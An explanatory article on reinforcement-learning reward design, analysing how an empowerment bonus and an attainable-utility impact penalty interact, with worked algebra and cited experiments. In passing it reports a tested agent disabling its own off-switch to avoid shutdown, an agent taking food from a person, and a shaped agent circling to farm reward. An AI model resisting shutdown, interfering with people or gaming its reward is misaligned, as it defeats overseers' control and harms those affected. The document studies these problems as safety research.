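# Time horizons, scales and estimation error when an empowerment bonus and an attainable-utility penalty share one reward

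## What are an empowerment bonus and an attainable-utility penalty?

An empowerment bonus and an attainable-utility penalty are two terms that a designer can add to the reward of a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The bonus increases the reward when the agent is in a state from which its actions can bring about many different futures. The penalty reduces the reward for actions that change how well the agent could pursue goals other than its own. Empowerment was introduced in 2005 in research on artificial life. The penalty came more than a decade later from research on AI safety, out of concern that agents do damage their designers forgot to forbid. Gaining control over the world often makes an agent better at other goals too, so the same action can increase both the bonus and the penalty.

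### Reward, discounting and value

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state s, which for a household robot might be the positions of the robot and every object in the room. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s,a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Such a system is a Markov decision process.

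The agent tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight a reward loses for each step of delay. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent with γ near zero short-sighted, while an agent with γ near one still gives substantial weight to rewards far in the future. Discounting also keeps the sum finite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives that the sum can never exceed the largest single reward divided by 1−γ. A steady reward of 1 per step gives a sum of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

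The same number, 1/(1−γ), is the agent's effective horizon in steps, though rewards beyond it still count. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and rewards further away carry about 37 per cent of the total weight. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the horizon more strictly, as the smallest number of steps after which the remaining weight is no more than a chosen tolerance. With the same γ and a tolerance of 5 per cent, this horizon is 299 steps.

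The optimal value V*(s) is the largest discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onward. The optimal Q-value Q*(s,a) is the largest it can expect if it first takes action a in s, so V*(s) is the highest Q-value available in s. Both depend on the reward function, so the same state can have a high value for one goal and a low value for another. The attainable-utility penalty uses this dependence.

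### Empowerment

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment as a measure of how good a situation is that a designer would not have to rewrite for each task. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) motivates it with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they reach that view without working through all the lives they might lead with and without it. Having options is valuable in itself, and empowerment is a numerical measure of those options.

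The number comes from information theory, which measures how much a message can tell its receiver. Take the agent's next n actions as the message and the state of the world after those n steps as what the receiver reads. Mutual information, written I, is the uncertainty about that future state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Its value depends on how often the agent would choose each sequence of actions. Empowerment takes the choice that makes it largest:

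E_n(s) = max over p(a₁,…,a_n) of I(a₁,…,a_n ; s_n | s)

This maximum is called the channel capacity and is measured in bits. The number of actions, n, is the empowerment horizon. In this basic version, the agent commits to all n actions before taking the first.

In a deterministic world, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the resulting state. The agent then does best by making each reachable state equally likely, and empowerment reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable states. Four reachable states give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and eight give 3 bits.

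Klyubin and his co-authors illustrated the idea with a maze in which an agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay put. On open floor, one step can end in five cells (2.32 bits), two steps in 13 (3.70 bits) and five steps in 61 (5.93 bits). At the closed end of a long, straight corridor, five steps can end in only six cells (2.58 bits). The agent has 3,125 five-step sequences in either place, but only distinct end states count, and in the corridor most sequences finish in the same few cells.

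Randomness in the outcomes of actions lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent has two actions, each meant to lead to a different state, and each action leads to its intended state 90% of the time and to the other state 10% of the time. The agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the actions always worked. If the action has no effect on the outcome, empowerment is zero, however varied the outcomes are.

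Empowerment measures potential, so an agent with 5.93 bits of it need not go to any of those 61 cells, and an agent that maximises empowerment may stay still once it has found the best spot. Recent work often uses a measure closely related to the n-step one, in which the message is a choice among whole behaviours ("skills") that react to events, and the receiver reads a state from a discounted range of future times.

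### The attainable-utility penalty

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses the problem that designers often write the wrong reward function. They can correct it later, but the correction is useless if a factory robot has already broken a machine it needs for the right goal. The designers cannot tell the robot which things matter, because that is what they failed to write down. The paper proposes tracking the robot's ability to achieve a handful of other goals, even arbitrary ones, on the theory that an action which ruins its ability to achieve the unknown right goal will usually affect its ability to achieve many others.

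Each of these other goals is an auxiliary reward function R_i. The agent never receives its reward. It only estimates the attainable utility, meaning the discounted reward it could collect if it did pursue R_i optimally. The auxiliary Q-value Q_i(s,a) is that attainable utility after taking action a in state s, and its calculation needs a discount factor, γ_aux, which may differ from the agent's own γ. For N auxiliary reward functions, the average change that an action causes is

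D(s,a) = (1/N) · Σ_i |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no-op)|

where the no-op is the action of doing nothing. The attainable-utility penalty is a weight λ times D(s,a). The average comes from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*; the 2019 version took a sum and divided it by a normalising scale. The bars mean that gains in ability cost as much as losses, whereas a gain-only penalty would leave losses free.

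In a small example, a robot is two moves from a storeroom, with a vase in the cell between them. One auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the vase intact. Another gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the robot in the storeroom. Let γ_aux be 0.9.

- If the robot does nothing, the vase can stay whole forever, which is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10. If the robot walks straight ahead it breaks the vase, and the value is 0. The change is 10.
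- After doing nothing, the robot could first be in the storeroom at the end of the third step, which is worth 0.81/(1−0.9) = 8.1. After walking ahead it could be there at the end of the second, which is worth 0.9/(1−0.9) = 9. The change is 0.9.

So D is (10 + 0.9)/2 = 5.45. Nearly all of it comes from the vase, because losing something permanently removes all the future reward it would have provided, while taking a step only changes when reward arrives. A sidestep that spares the vase and leaves the storeroom two moves away would incur no penalty.

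The penalty compares each action with doing nothing from the current state. If it measured change from the starting state instead, the agent would be penalised even when the hands of a clock moved. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted causes a different problem, which the 2019 paper illustrates with a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal. After collecting the reward, the robot can lower its penalty by throwing the vase away, because the vase would have been thrown away if the robot had never acted. Making a new comparison at each step removes that incentive.

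The penalty can also be too small when an agent avoids shutdown. Turner and his co-authors consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps, with one auxiliary reward function that rewards staying on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the auxiliary Q-values for disabling the switch immediately and for waiting are close together. Turner and his co-authors calculate them as 1/(1−γ) and γ/(1−γ), which makes the penalty 1 before weighting. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1−γ), or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments. The simplest version of the agent did disable the switch. Turner and his co-authors addressed this by using a model of the world to compare outcomes several steps later.

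### The combined reward

An agent with both terms receives, at each step,

R(s,a) + β·E_n(s) − λ·D(s,a)

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| R(s,a) | Reward for the task itself | reward |
| γ | The agent's own discount factor | none |
| E_n(s) | Empowerment of the current state at horizon n | bits |
| β | Weight of the empowerment bonus | reward per bit |
| D(s,a) | Average change in auxiliary Q-values against the no-op | auxiliary reward |
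| γ_aux | Discount factor for the auxiliary Q-values | none |
| λ | Weight of the attainable-utility penalty | reward per unit of auxiliary reward |

The bonus half of this formula matches a proposal by Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*. They point out that adding a precomputed bonus that depends only on the state still leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. The same holds for the penalty if the auxiliary Q-values are the true optimal ones, because those don't change with the agent's behaviour either. The combined reward therefore always has an optimal policy, but it is an open question what that policy does.

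The bonus depends on the agent's current state, while the penalty applies to the action it takes. Suppose the robot in the vase example can reach four states, and β and λ are both 0.1. Walking through the vase then adds a bonus of 0.2 and subtracts a penalty of 0.545, while doing nothing adds the same bonus and subtracts nothing. Because the bonus is the same for every action available in the current state, it cannot favour one of them at that step. It influences the choice only through the next state, where the agent receives that state's bonus at every step it remains.

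### Why a designer might want both

The case for the bonus is strongest when task reward is sparse. A robot rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it gets any signal to learn from. Leibfried and his co-authors expected empowerment to help most at the start of training, when the agent's behaviour is still poor. In 2019 they reported better early performance and competitive final performance on simulated robots.

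The newest evidence points the same way. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimated empowerment from recorded data and used it to guide exploration in simulated maze, ball-pushing and block-moving tasks with sparse rewards. Their bonus sped up learning and raised success in five combinations of task and dataset and matched the baseline in the rest. They did not add empowerment to the reward because, they write, doing so can keep an agent from leaving highly empowered states. Instead, they trained a network to predict the highest empowerment anywhere along a trajectory, so an agent loses nothing by moving on. They added that prediction to the policy's training objective and faded its weight to zero by halfway through training. Their results therefore support using empowerment to guide exploration more than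 they support the plain term β·E_n(s), which never fades.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues trained agents on empowerment alone, which makes it clearer what the drive produces when nothing competes with it. They used Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and measured empowerment over the contents of the agent's inventory. The agents gathered wood and saplings, made a crafting table and then tools, walled themselves in against enemies and fought off zombies. They reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, against about 5.5 for the best earlier method that used no task reward.

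Collecting resources, reshaping the surroundings and staying alive count as success in a game, but they also make people uneasy about capable agents. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues, on theoretical grounds and without experiments, that power-seeking can follow directly from maximising empowerment. On the more familiar account, an agent seeks power only as a means to later reward. If the paper's argument is correct, a designer who adds the bonus gives the agent a motive for gaining power that the task may not have supplied, and so has reason to want a restraint in the same reward.

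The penalty might provide that restraint. It penalizes breakage, and because it also penalizes gains, it discourages an agent from amassing power, as the review *Low impact agency* (2023) notes. In its main test at scale, in 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried it in SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles in which living cell patterns grow and collapse and an agent can easily wreck them in passing. They used a single auxiliary reward function, which a small neural network derived from random exploration. On the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, the agent earned 111 per cent of the reward of an agent without the penalty and caused 39 per cent of its side effects. On an easier version of that task, without the random element, it caused 28 per cent of them and again earned more reward. Results were weaker on the other two tasks. On one, the penalty removed only a quarter of the side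 effects, and on the other it removed more than a third but reduced the reward somewhat. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving at all. This is another reason to pair the terms, since a bonus might get such an agent moving again.

### The proposal to penalise empowerment

Before anyone combined the two, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested subtracting empowerment from the reward. Empowerment measures an agent's potential for influence, so penalizing it could keep the agent out of positions from which it could easily cause side effects. For instance, a cleaning robot should preferably leave its water bucket outside a room of delicate electronic equipment, whether or not it plans to mop there.

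They doubted that this would work as it stood, for three reasons. An agent that can cut the power to a million houses by pressing a button has only one bit of empowerment by this measure, because it can either press or not press. If a bystander writes down an agent's every action, the agent has maximum empowerment, though its influence may be trivial. In the five-action maze, such a bystander would make all 3,125 five-step sequences end in different states and raise empowerment from 5.93 bits on open floor to 11.6. And an agent penalized for having options could reduce its penalty by destroying a vase, because it could then no longer choose whether to break it. They still thought the idea worth refining, and saw it as evidence that simple measures can capture very general notions of influence.

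The first two doubts concern the measure itself, so they remain when an empowerment penalty is changed to a bonus. The bonus would give the agent almost no reward for the master switch and a large reward for the company of a scribe. The third doubt applies only when empowerment is penalized. A bonus gives the agent a reason to keep the vase whole, and so does the attainable-utility penalty whenever some auxiliary reward function depends on the vase.

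Later authors raised further objections. Krakovna and colleagues, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), agreed that maximising empowerment would discourage irreversible damage, but warned that it would also encourage interference, such as blocking changes that people or natural processes would have brought about. Turner and his co-authors objected in 2019 that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), objected that empowerment can jump when the designer makes an arbitrary change to the horizon.

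### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on an empowerment bonus and an attainable-utility penalty together. The closest experiments use only one of the two. Zhao and colleagues, in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020), added β-weighted empowerment to a task reward, which changed an agent's preference between a short, dangerous route through a tunnel and a longer, safer one, but they used no impact penalty. *Be Considerate* (2021) discusses both attainable-utility penalties and a reward for empowerment, but the empowerment is that of a human the agent assists. The grid-world agent in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) likewise manages people's power, not its own. We therefore have to work out how the two terms behave in one reward from their definitions and from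 experiments on each alone.

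## Do the bonus and the penalty simply cancel?

The bonus and the penalty do not generally cancel. The agent receives the empowerment bonus at every step, based on its current state, but it receives the attainable-utility penalty only at the step where its action changes what it could achieve. A move that brings lasting control is therefore penalized once but raises the bonus for as long as the control lasts. The two terms do cancel in one special case. The algebra used to find that case and the worked examples after it are calculations from the definitions, not published results.

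### A level and a change

Suppose a robot picks up the key to a workshop at step 10, and holding the key raises its empowerment by 1 bit for good. The robot receives an extra β at every step from step 11 onwards, but it is penalized for the key only at step 10, when the auxiliary Q-values for picking up the key differ from those for doing nothing. From step 11 it has the key whether it acts or not, so the key no longer affects the comparison. A robot that starts with the key receives the bonus without any penalty for the key.

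Turner and colleagues deliberately designed the penalty this way in 2019. If the agent compared its situation with a world in which it had never acted, it would be penalized repeatedly for a single action, for as long as the effect lasted. A repeated penalty would match the bonus more closely, but it would also bring back the incentive to throw the rescued vase away.

Penalizing an effect only once also has a drawback, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) show with a small example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. An agent that looks several steps ahead is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no penalty and the agent has no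 reason to close it. Krakovna and her co-authors recommend comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing from the start.

An extra β per step, starting one step from now and lasting forever, has a discounted value of γβ/(1−γ), which is 99β when γ is 0.99. The one-time penalty must exceed that sum to keep the robot from taking the key. Whether it does depends on how much the key raises attainable utility, and a theorem from 1999 helps explain this dependence.

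### Potential-based shaping

Designers often use reward shaping, which adds extra reward to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but it can go badly wrong. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recalls a well-known case from 1998 in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for making progress. The agent rode in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly instead of going to the goal.

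Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, add

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. The policies that were optimal without the extra reward are then exactly the ones that are optimal with it, whatever potential the designer chose. The theorem also has a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant to it, any other change of this kind can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

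The proof is to add up the discounted shaping rewards along a path. The potential of each intermediate state appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, and these terms cancel. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so every policy that starts in s₀ gets the same total, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies does not change.

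Suppose γ = 0.99 and two neighbouring states have potentials 2 and 3. Stepping up earns 0.99·3 − 2 = 0.97, and stepping back down earns 0.99·2 − 3 = −1.02. Discounted to the start, the round trip is worth 0.97 − 0.99·1.02 = −0.0398. An agent that stays in the lower state for two steps gets −0.02 each time, which has the same discounted total of −0.0398, so the round trip gains nothing over standing still.

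The empowerment bonus does not have this form. An agent that stays in a highly empowered state keeps collecting it, so the bonus can change which policies are optimal.

### Splitting the penalty in two

The penalty is a mixture. To see this, make some simplifying assumptions:

- The auxiliary reward functions depend only on the current state.
- γ_aux equals γ.
- The no-op leaves the state as it is.
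- The penalty is signed, so it charges the agent for gains in attainable utility and refunds it for losses.
- The task never ends.

Write V_i(s) for the attainable utility of auxiliary reward function R_i in state s, and V(s) for the average over all of them. If action a leads to s′, then

Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s) + γV_i(s′)

Q_i(s,no-op) = R_i(s) + γV_i(s)

The immediate rewards are the same and drop out of the difference. The average charge is λγ(V(s′) − V(s)), and adding and subtracting λV(s) turns it into

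λγ(V(s′) − V(s)) = λ[γV(s′) − V(s)] + λ(1−γ)V(s)

The part in square brackets is potential-based shaping. Because it is subtracted from the reward, its potential is −λV. By the theorem, it does not affect which policies are optimal. The remaining term, λ(1−γ)V(s), penalizes the agent at every step in proportion to the level of its attainable utility.

The quantity (1−γ)V(s) is the steady auxiliary reward per step that would be worth as much as everything the agent could collect from s. If the agent could collect 1 per step forever, V would be 100 at γ = 0.99, and (1−γ)V would be 1.

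Krakovna and colleagues use nearly the same expression for the opposite purpose. To discourage side effects, they reward the agent at every step before the last with a weight times (1−γ) times the average value of possible future tasks. Their agent does better by keeping its options, whereas an agent under the signed penalty does better, at the optimum, by giving them up, because it gains reward whenever it becomes less able. The absolute value in the actual penalty removes this unwelcome property.

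With the shaping part gone, the agent's optimal policies are the same as if its reward were

R(s,a) + βE_n(s) − λ(1−γ)V(s)

The bonus and the penalty therefore cancel if βE_n(s) − λ(1−γ)V(s) is the same in every state, since adding a constant to the reward at every step of an endless task doesn't change how policies rank. If cancelling means leaving the optimal policies unchanged for every task, this is also the only case in which they cancel. Suppose the expression is larger in s′ than in s, and the agent can move from s to s′. A designer could set a slightly higher task reward for staying in s, but not high enough to offset that gap. Staying would then be optimal under the task reward alone, but the agent would leave because of the bonus and the penalty.

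The condition requires every extra bit of empowerment, anywhere in the environment, to come with the same rise in V, β/(λ(1−γ)). The definitions don't ensure this. Empowerment depends on how many different futures the agent can bring about n steps ahead, regardless of their value, while V depends on the discounted reward the agent could obtain over the whole future.

### The same bit at two prices

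Even moves that end in the same place can violate the condition. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose that walking through a door permanently adds 1 bit of empowerment. The only auxiliary reward function gives 0.5 per step on the near side of the door and 1 per step on the far side. Walking through adds 99β in bonus, as before.

Suppose first that the door is about to lock permanently, so the agent can only go through now. It could collect 1 per step forever after walking through, so V is 100, but only 0.5 per step after doing nothing, so V is 50. The penalty is 0.99·50·λ = 49.5λ. It stops the move when 49.5λ exceeds 99β, that is, when λ exceeds 2β.

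Suppose the door never locks. V is again 100 after the agent walks through. If the agent does nothing, it can still walk through one step later, collecting 0.5 once and 1 per step from then on, so V is 0.5 + 0.99·100 = 99.5. The penalty falls to 0.495λ, and λ has to exceed 200β to stop the move.

The agent ends up in the same room with the same extra bit, but the penalty is a hundred times smaller. Optimal value already includes gains the agent could make later, so taking a gain now that would still be available later changes optimal value only by the amount a short delay would lose. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a one-step comparison with the no-op gives too small a penalty in such cases, and the agent that disabled its off-switch is one such case.

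Most opportunities fall in between. If an open door stays open for another step with a fixed probability, V after doing nothing is a weighted average of 99.5 and 50.

| Probability that the door is still open at the next step | V after doing nothing | Charge for walking through | λ needed to stop the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 49.5λ | 2β |
| 0.5 | 74.75 | 25.0λ | 4.0β |
| 0.9 | 94.55 | 5.4λ | 18β |
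| 0.99 | 99.005 | 0.99λ | 101β |
| 1 | 99.5 | 0.495λ | 200β |

No single ratio of λ to β suits an environment with several such doors. With λ at 20β, the agent does not go through a door that has a one-in-ten chance of locking at each step, but does go through one that has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The penalty restrains the agent most when an opportunity is fleeting, and hardly restrains it from picking up materials that will still be available later.

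A penalty at the strong end of the scale can help stop an agent from interfering with people. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that takes food away from a person who is about to eat it, because some future task might need the food. When they tested such a case in a grid world, an agent rewarded for the value of future tasks interfered until they added a comparison with doing nothing. An empowerment bonus encourages the same behaviour if taking the food adds a bit to the agent's empowerment. But food that someone is about to eat is a now-or-never opportunity, so the penalty for taking it is close to its maximum.

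The examples assume that walking through an open door adds one bit of empowerment. At a long enough empowerment horizon, it may add less, because the rooms beyond the door already count towards empowerment on the near side.

### Where the assumptions fail

The door that locks already breaks one of the assumptions, because doing nothing changes the state. The threshold of 2β still holds, since it comes directly from the definition of the penalty and not from the split. The split also survives in a more general form. If doing nothing leads from s to a state s₀, the level charge is

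λ[V(s) − γV(s₀)]

which reduces to λ(1−γ)V(s) when the two states are the same. The expression in brackets is the auxiliary reward the agent collects now plus what one idle step would cost it later. In a world that changes by itself, the bonus has to match this quantity, up to a constant, for the terms to cancel.

The assumption about auxiliary rewards fits the 2019 experiments of Turner and his co-authors better than their theory. The theory allows these rewards to depend on the action, but the experiments drew them at random over states. With action-dependent rewards, the penalty would also include the immediate difference in reward between acting and doing nothing, which is not a change in V. A smaller discrepancy arises when an auxiliary reward is given for the state in which a step ends, as in the vase example. The penalty then loses its factor γ, and the thresholds for the two doors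 become 1.98β and 198β.

Setting γ_aux different from γ does not prevent the split, but it multiplies the level charge by γ_aux/γ and, more importantly, changes V. There is a theoretical reason to expect the two discounts to differ. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner analyses a game in which the agent acts for a while before it learns its designer's true objective. Reward functions that resemble the attainable-utility penalty solve this game, and, to Turner's surprise, the discount in their side-effect term is strictly below the agent's own.

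The signed penalty is the least realistic of the assumptions. Both door examples involve only gains, for which the signed and actual penalties are equal. If the agent walked back, the signed penalty would add back what it had subtracted, while the actual penalty would subtract again. The total actual penalty along a path therefore doesn't depend only on where the path starts and ends. The two penalties also differ when there are several auxiliary reward functions, because in a signed average a gain for one can offset a loss for another.

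Most experiments also use tasks that end, but a constant bonus is harmless only if the task goes on forever. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that per-step bonuses can favour longer runs in a task that stops at a goal. Suppose the bonus exceeds the level charge by 0.02 in every state. At γ = 0.99, an agent that never finishes collects 2 in total, twice what it would get by immediately reaching a goal worth 1. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by dropping the factor (1−γ) at the final step. If the value of future tasks stays constant, their agent then receives the same total however long it takes.

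The shaping theorem can also fail when an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10; the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. An agent in a neighbouring state with potential 0 receives 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second, so it chooses the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. This happens because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish in a finite episode. Grześ proves that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops restores the theorem.

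The penalty's own potential meets this condition when the agent reaches a true final state, where V is zero because no further auxiliary reward is available, but not when a time limit cuts the episode short. In the 2019 grid worlds, an episode ended after at most 20 steps, and the agent could not observe the step count, so its auxiliary Q-values could not fall to zero as the limit approached. At the discount factor of 0.996 used there, 92 per cent of the last state's potential remains in the total after 20 steps.

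A time limit also means the agent collects the bonus over fewer steps. If the agent walks through the door on the first of 20 steps, with γ at 0.99, the extra bit of empowerment adds about 17β instead of 99β. If the agent calculates V as though the task went on forever, the penalty stays the same, so the thresholds drop to about 0.35β for the door that locks and 35β for the door that stays open.

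### Paying for changes in empowerment instead

Since the mismatch comes from setting a level against a change, a designer might try paying the bonus on changes as well. The obvious candidate is to replace βE_n(s) with

β[γE_n(s′) − E_n(s)]

This is potential-based shaping with βE_n as the potential, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. At γ = 0.99, a move that adds 1 bit earns the agent an extra 0.99β immediately. From the next step on, holding the bit reduces its reward by 0.01β per step, and the discounted sum of those reductions is also 0.99β. The two cancel, so the bonus no longer opposes the penalty. In the door examples, any positive λ would stop the agent from walking through unless the task gave it a reason to.

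Leaving out the factor γ preserves a hundredth of the old bonus on levels, because the plain change β[E_n(s′) − E_n(s)] equals the shaping term plus β(1−γ)E_n(s′). The agent earns β once for the extra bit and keeps it. The penalty now stops the move when λ exceeds about 0.02β at the door that locks and about 2β at the door that stays open. Both thresholds are roughly a hundredth of what they were, but their ratio is still 100, so making both terms depend on changes does not make them cancel.

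Shaping still affects how an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that has no shaping rewards but starts with Q-values higher by Φ(s). The two agents also choose the same actions if their choices depend only on differences between the Q-values in a state. A bonus on changes in empowerment therefore acts like an initial estimate that each bit is worth β, which the agent corrects with experience.

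Initial Q-values can greatly affect how long an agent takes to find its first goal. In a deterministic environment, this time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions if the Q-values start above the true ones. Wiewiora notes that it may grow exponentially if they start below. A large enough β can therefore help with sparse rewards by raising the starting Q-values, without changing the optimal policy. The shaping part of the signed penalty lowers the starting Q-values by λV(s), most of all in states from which the agent could achieve a lot.

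One experimental result is hard to reconcile with this. In 2020 Turner and colleagues found that agents with the penalty learned quickly in SafeLife. On the easiest task, an agent without the penalty needed 2 million steps to converge. An agent with the penalty spent its first 1.1 million steps on preparation, matched the other agent by step 2.5 million and overtook it by step 2.8 million. They suggested that the penalty "might be acting as a shaping reward". The split shows that a signed penalty does contain a shaping term, but this term lowers the starting values, which gives no obvious reason for faster learning. Their penalty also used absolute values rather than signed differences, and they raised λ throughout training. Wiewiora's proof concerns agents that store their Q-values in a table, so it doesn't automatically apply to the neural networks in SafeLife.

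Agents usually have to estimate empowerment as they learn, so the potential changes during training. Bahrpeyma explains that the theorem extends to a changing potential if each shaping reward uses the potential at the time of departure for the state the agent leaves, and the potential at the time of arrival for the state it enters. Mixing versions from different stages of training breaks the cancellation along the path. When the potential depends on the agent's own learned estimates, even correct pairing does not guarantee that the original task's optimal policies remain optimal.

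Turning an exploration bonus into shaping can also remove the benefit the bonus was meant to provide. Bahrpeyma reviews several such conversions, including one that subtracts every bonus again before the episode ends. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, the shaping-style conversions did no better than exploration without any shaping. A different correction, which the agent computes from its own value estimates and applies to individual actions, kept the benefit of the bonus in that game.

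## Do reachable states and attainable utility rise together?

Reachable states and attainable utility usually rise together, but at different rates, and either can rise while the other stays constant. The bonus and the penalty cancel only if every extra bit of empowerment comes with the same rise in attainable utility, so any difference in growth stops them from canceling.

### Growth with the number of options

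Suppose a robot is in a room with N cells and can move from any cell to any other in one step, or stay where it is. (N is the number of cells here, not the number of auxiliary reward functions.) Its empowerment is log₂ N bits at every horizon. A designer then draws an auxiliary reward for each cell, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A robot that pursued this reward function would go to the best cell and stay there. The chance that all N rewards lie below x is xᴺ, so the average reward of the best cell is N/(N+1).

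Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power by an average of this kind. Their measure, POWER, starts from the average attainable utility over a distribution of reward functions. It leaves out the reward of the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescales the rest to a reward per step:

POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

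POWER provably cannot exceed the highest reward of any state, averaged over reward functions. A state has this maximum POWER if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. The robot's room meets both conditions, so its POWER is N/(N+1) at any discount factor.

A designer could instead use one auxiliary reward function per cell, which gives 1 for each step in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Krakovna and her co-authors point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that attainable utility then measures which states the agent can reach, provided it can collect each reward only once. Each new reachable cell lets the agent earn reward from one more function, so the sum over all functions, again as a reward per step, grows in proportion to N. The growth stays linear if the sum is divided by the number of functions, because that number is fixed.

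| Cells (N) | Empowerment (log₂ N) | Average best reward (N/(N+1)) | Sum over one goal per cell (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.667 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 0.800 | 4 |
| 32 | 5 bits | 0.970 | 32 |
| 64 | 6 bits | 0.985 | 64 |

Each doubling of the number of cells the robot can reach adds 1 bit of empowerment. The average best reward rises by 0.133 when the number of reachable cells goes from 2 to 4, but by only 0.015 when it goes from 32 to 64, because the average best reward among 32 cells is already close to the maximum of 1.

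Suppose the robot has a single chance to open a door that permanently doubles the number of cells. With γ at 0.99, the extra bit is worth 99β. Going from 2 cells to 4 raises the average attainable utility by 13.2 and incurs a penalty of 13.1λ, so the bonus and penalty balance when λ is 7.6β. Going from 32 cells to 64 incurs a penalty of only 1.46λ, so λ would have to be 68β. A λ that balances the first doubling is therefore about nine times too small for the last, and would leave the robot indifferent to going from 2 cells to 4 but strongly drawn to going from 32 to 64.

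Using one auxiliary reward function per cell reverses the problem, because the first doubling of reachable cells makes two more functions attainable and the last makes 32 more. In a building of 64 cells, with the penalty averaged over all 64 functions, λ would have to be 32β for the penalty to match the bonus at the first doubling and 2β at the last. A designer who set λ by the first doubling would make the penalty for the last one 16 times too large.

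The growth rate depends on how the designer draws the rewards, and at least one choice nearly matches the logarithm. In an exponential distribution, most rewards are small, a few are large, and there is no upper limit. If the average reward is 1, the best of N draws averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is 1.50 for 2 cells, 2.08 for 4, 4.06 for 32 and 4.74 for 64. The first doubling adds 0.58 and the last adds 0.69, so a single ratio of weights would nearly balance the bonus and the penalty in both cases. This remedy relies on a room in which every cell is one step from every other. It also needs many auxiliary reward functions, since rare large rewards make the average of a few draws unreliable.

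With uniform rewards too, a gain in empowerment can go unpenalized if the list of auxiliary reward functions is short. When the number of reachable cells doubles, the best cell is equally likely to be an old one or a new one. With a single function, the robot therefore has an even chance of gaining one bit of empowerment with no change in attainable utility, and so no penalty. With five independent functions, the chance that none of the attainable utilities changes is 1 in 32.

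### A guaranteed minimum

Researchers have long suspected that empowerment brings some ability to earn reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment as a proxy for an agent's capability and argues that higher empowerment means higher expected task reward if rewards are uniformly distributed. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner conjectured that some function of empowerment is a lower bound on POWER, because an agent can at least choose the most rewarding of the states it can reach after a given number of steps.

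In October 2026, Ji, Levine and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They use the version of empowerment in which the agent chooses among skills, and each skill produces a probability distribution over future states. They prove that empowerment is a radius, the distance from the most central distribution to the furthest ones the agent can produce, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). The agent can therefore reach very different futures from an empowered state.

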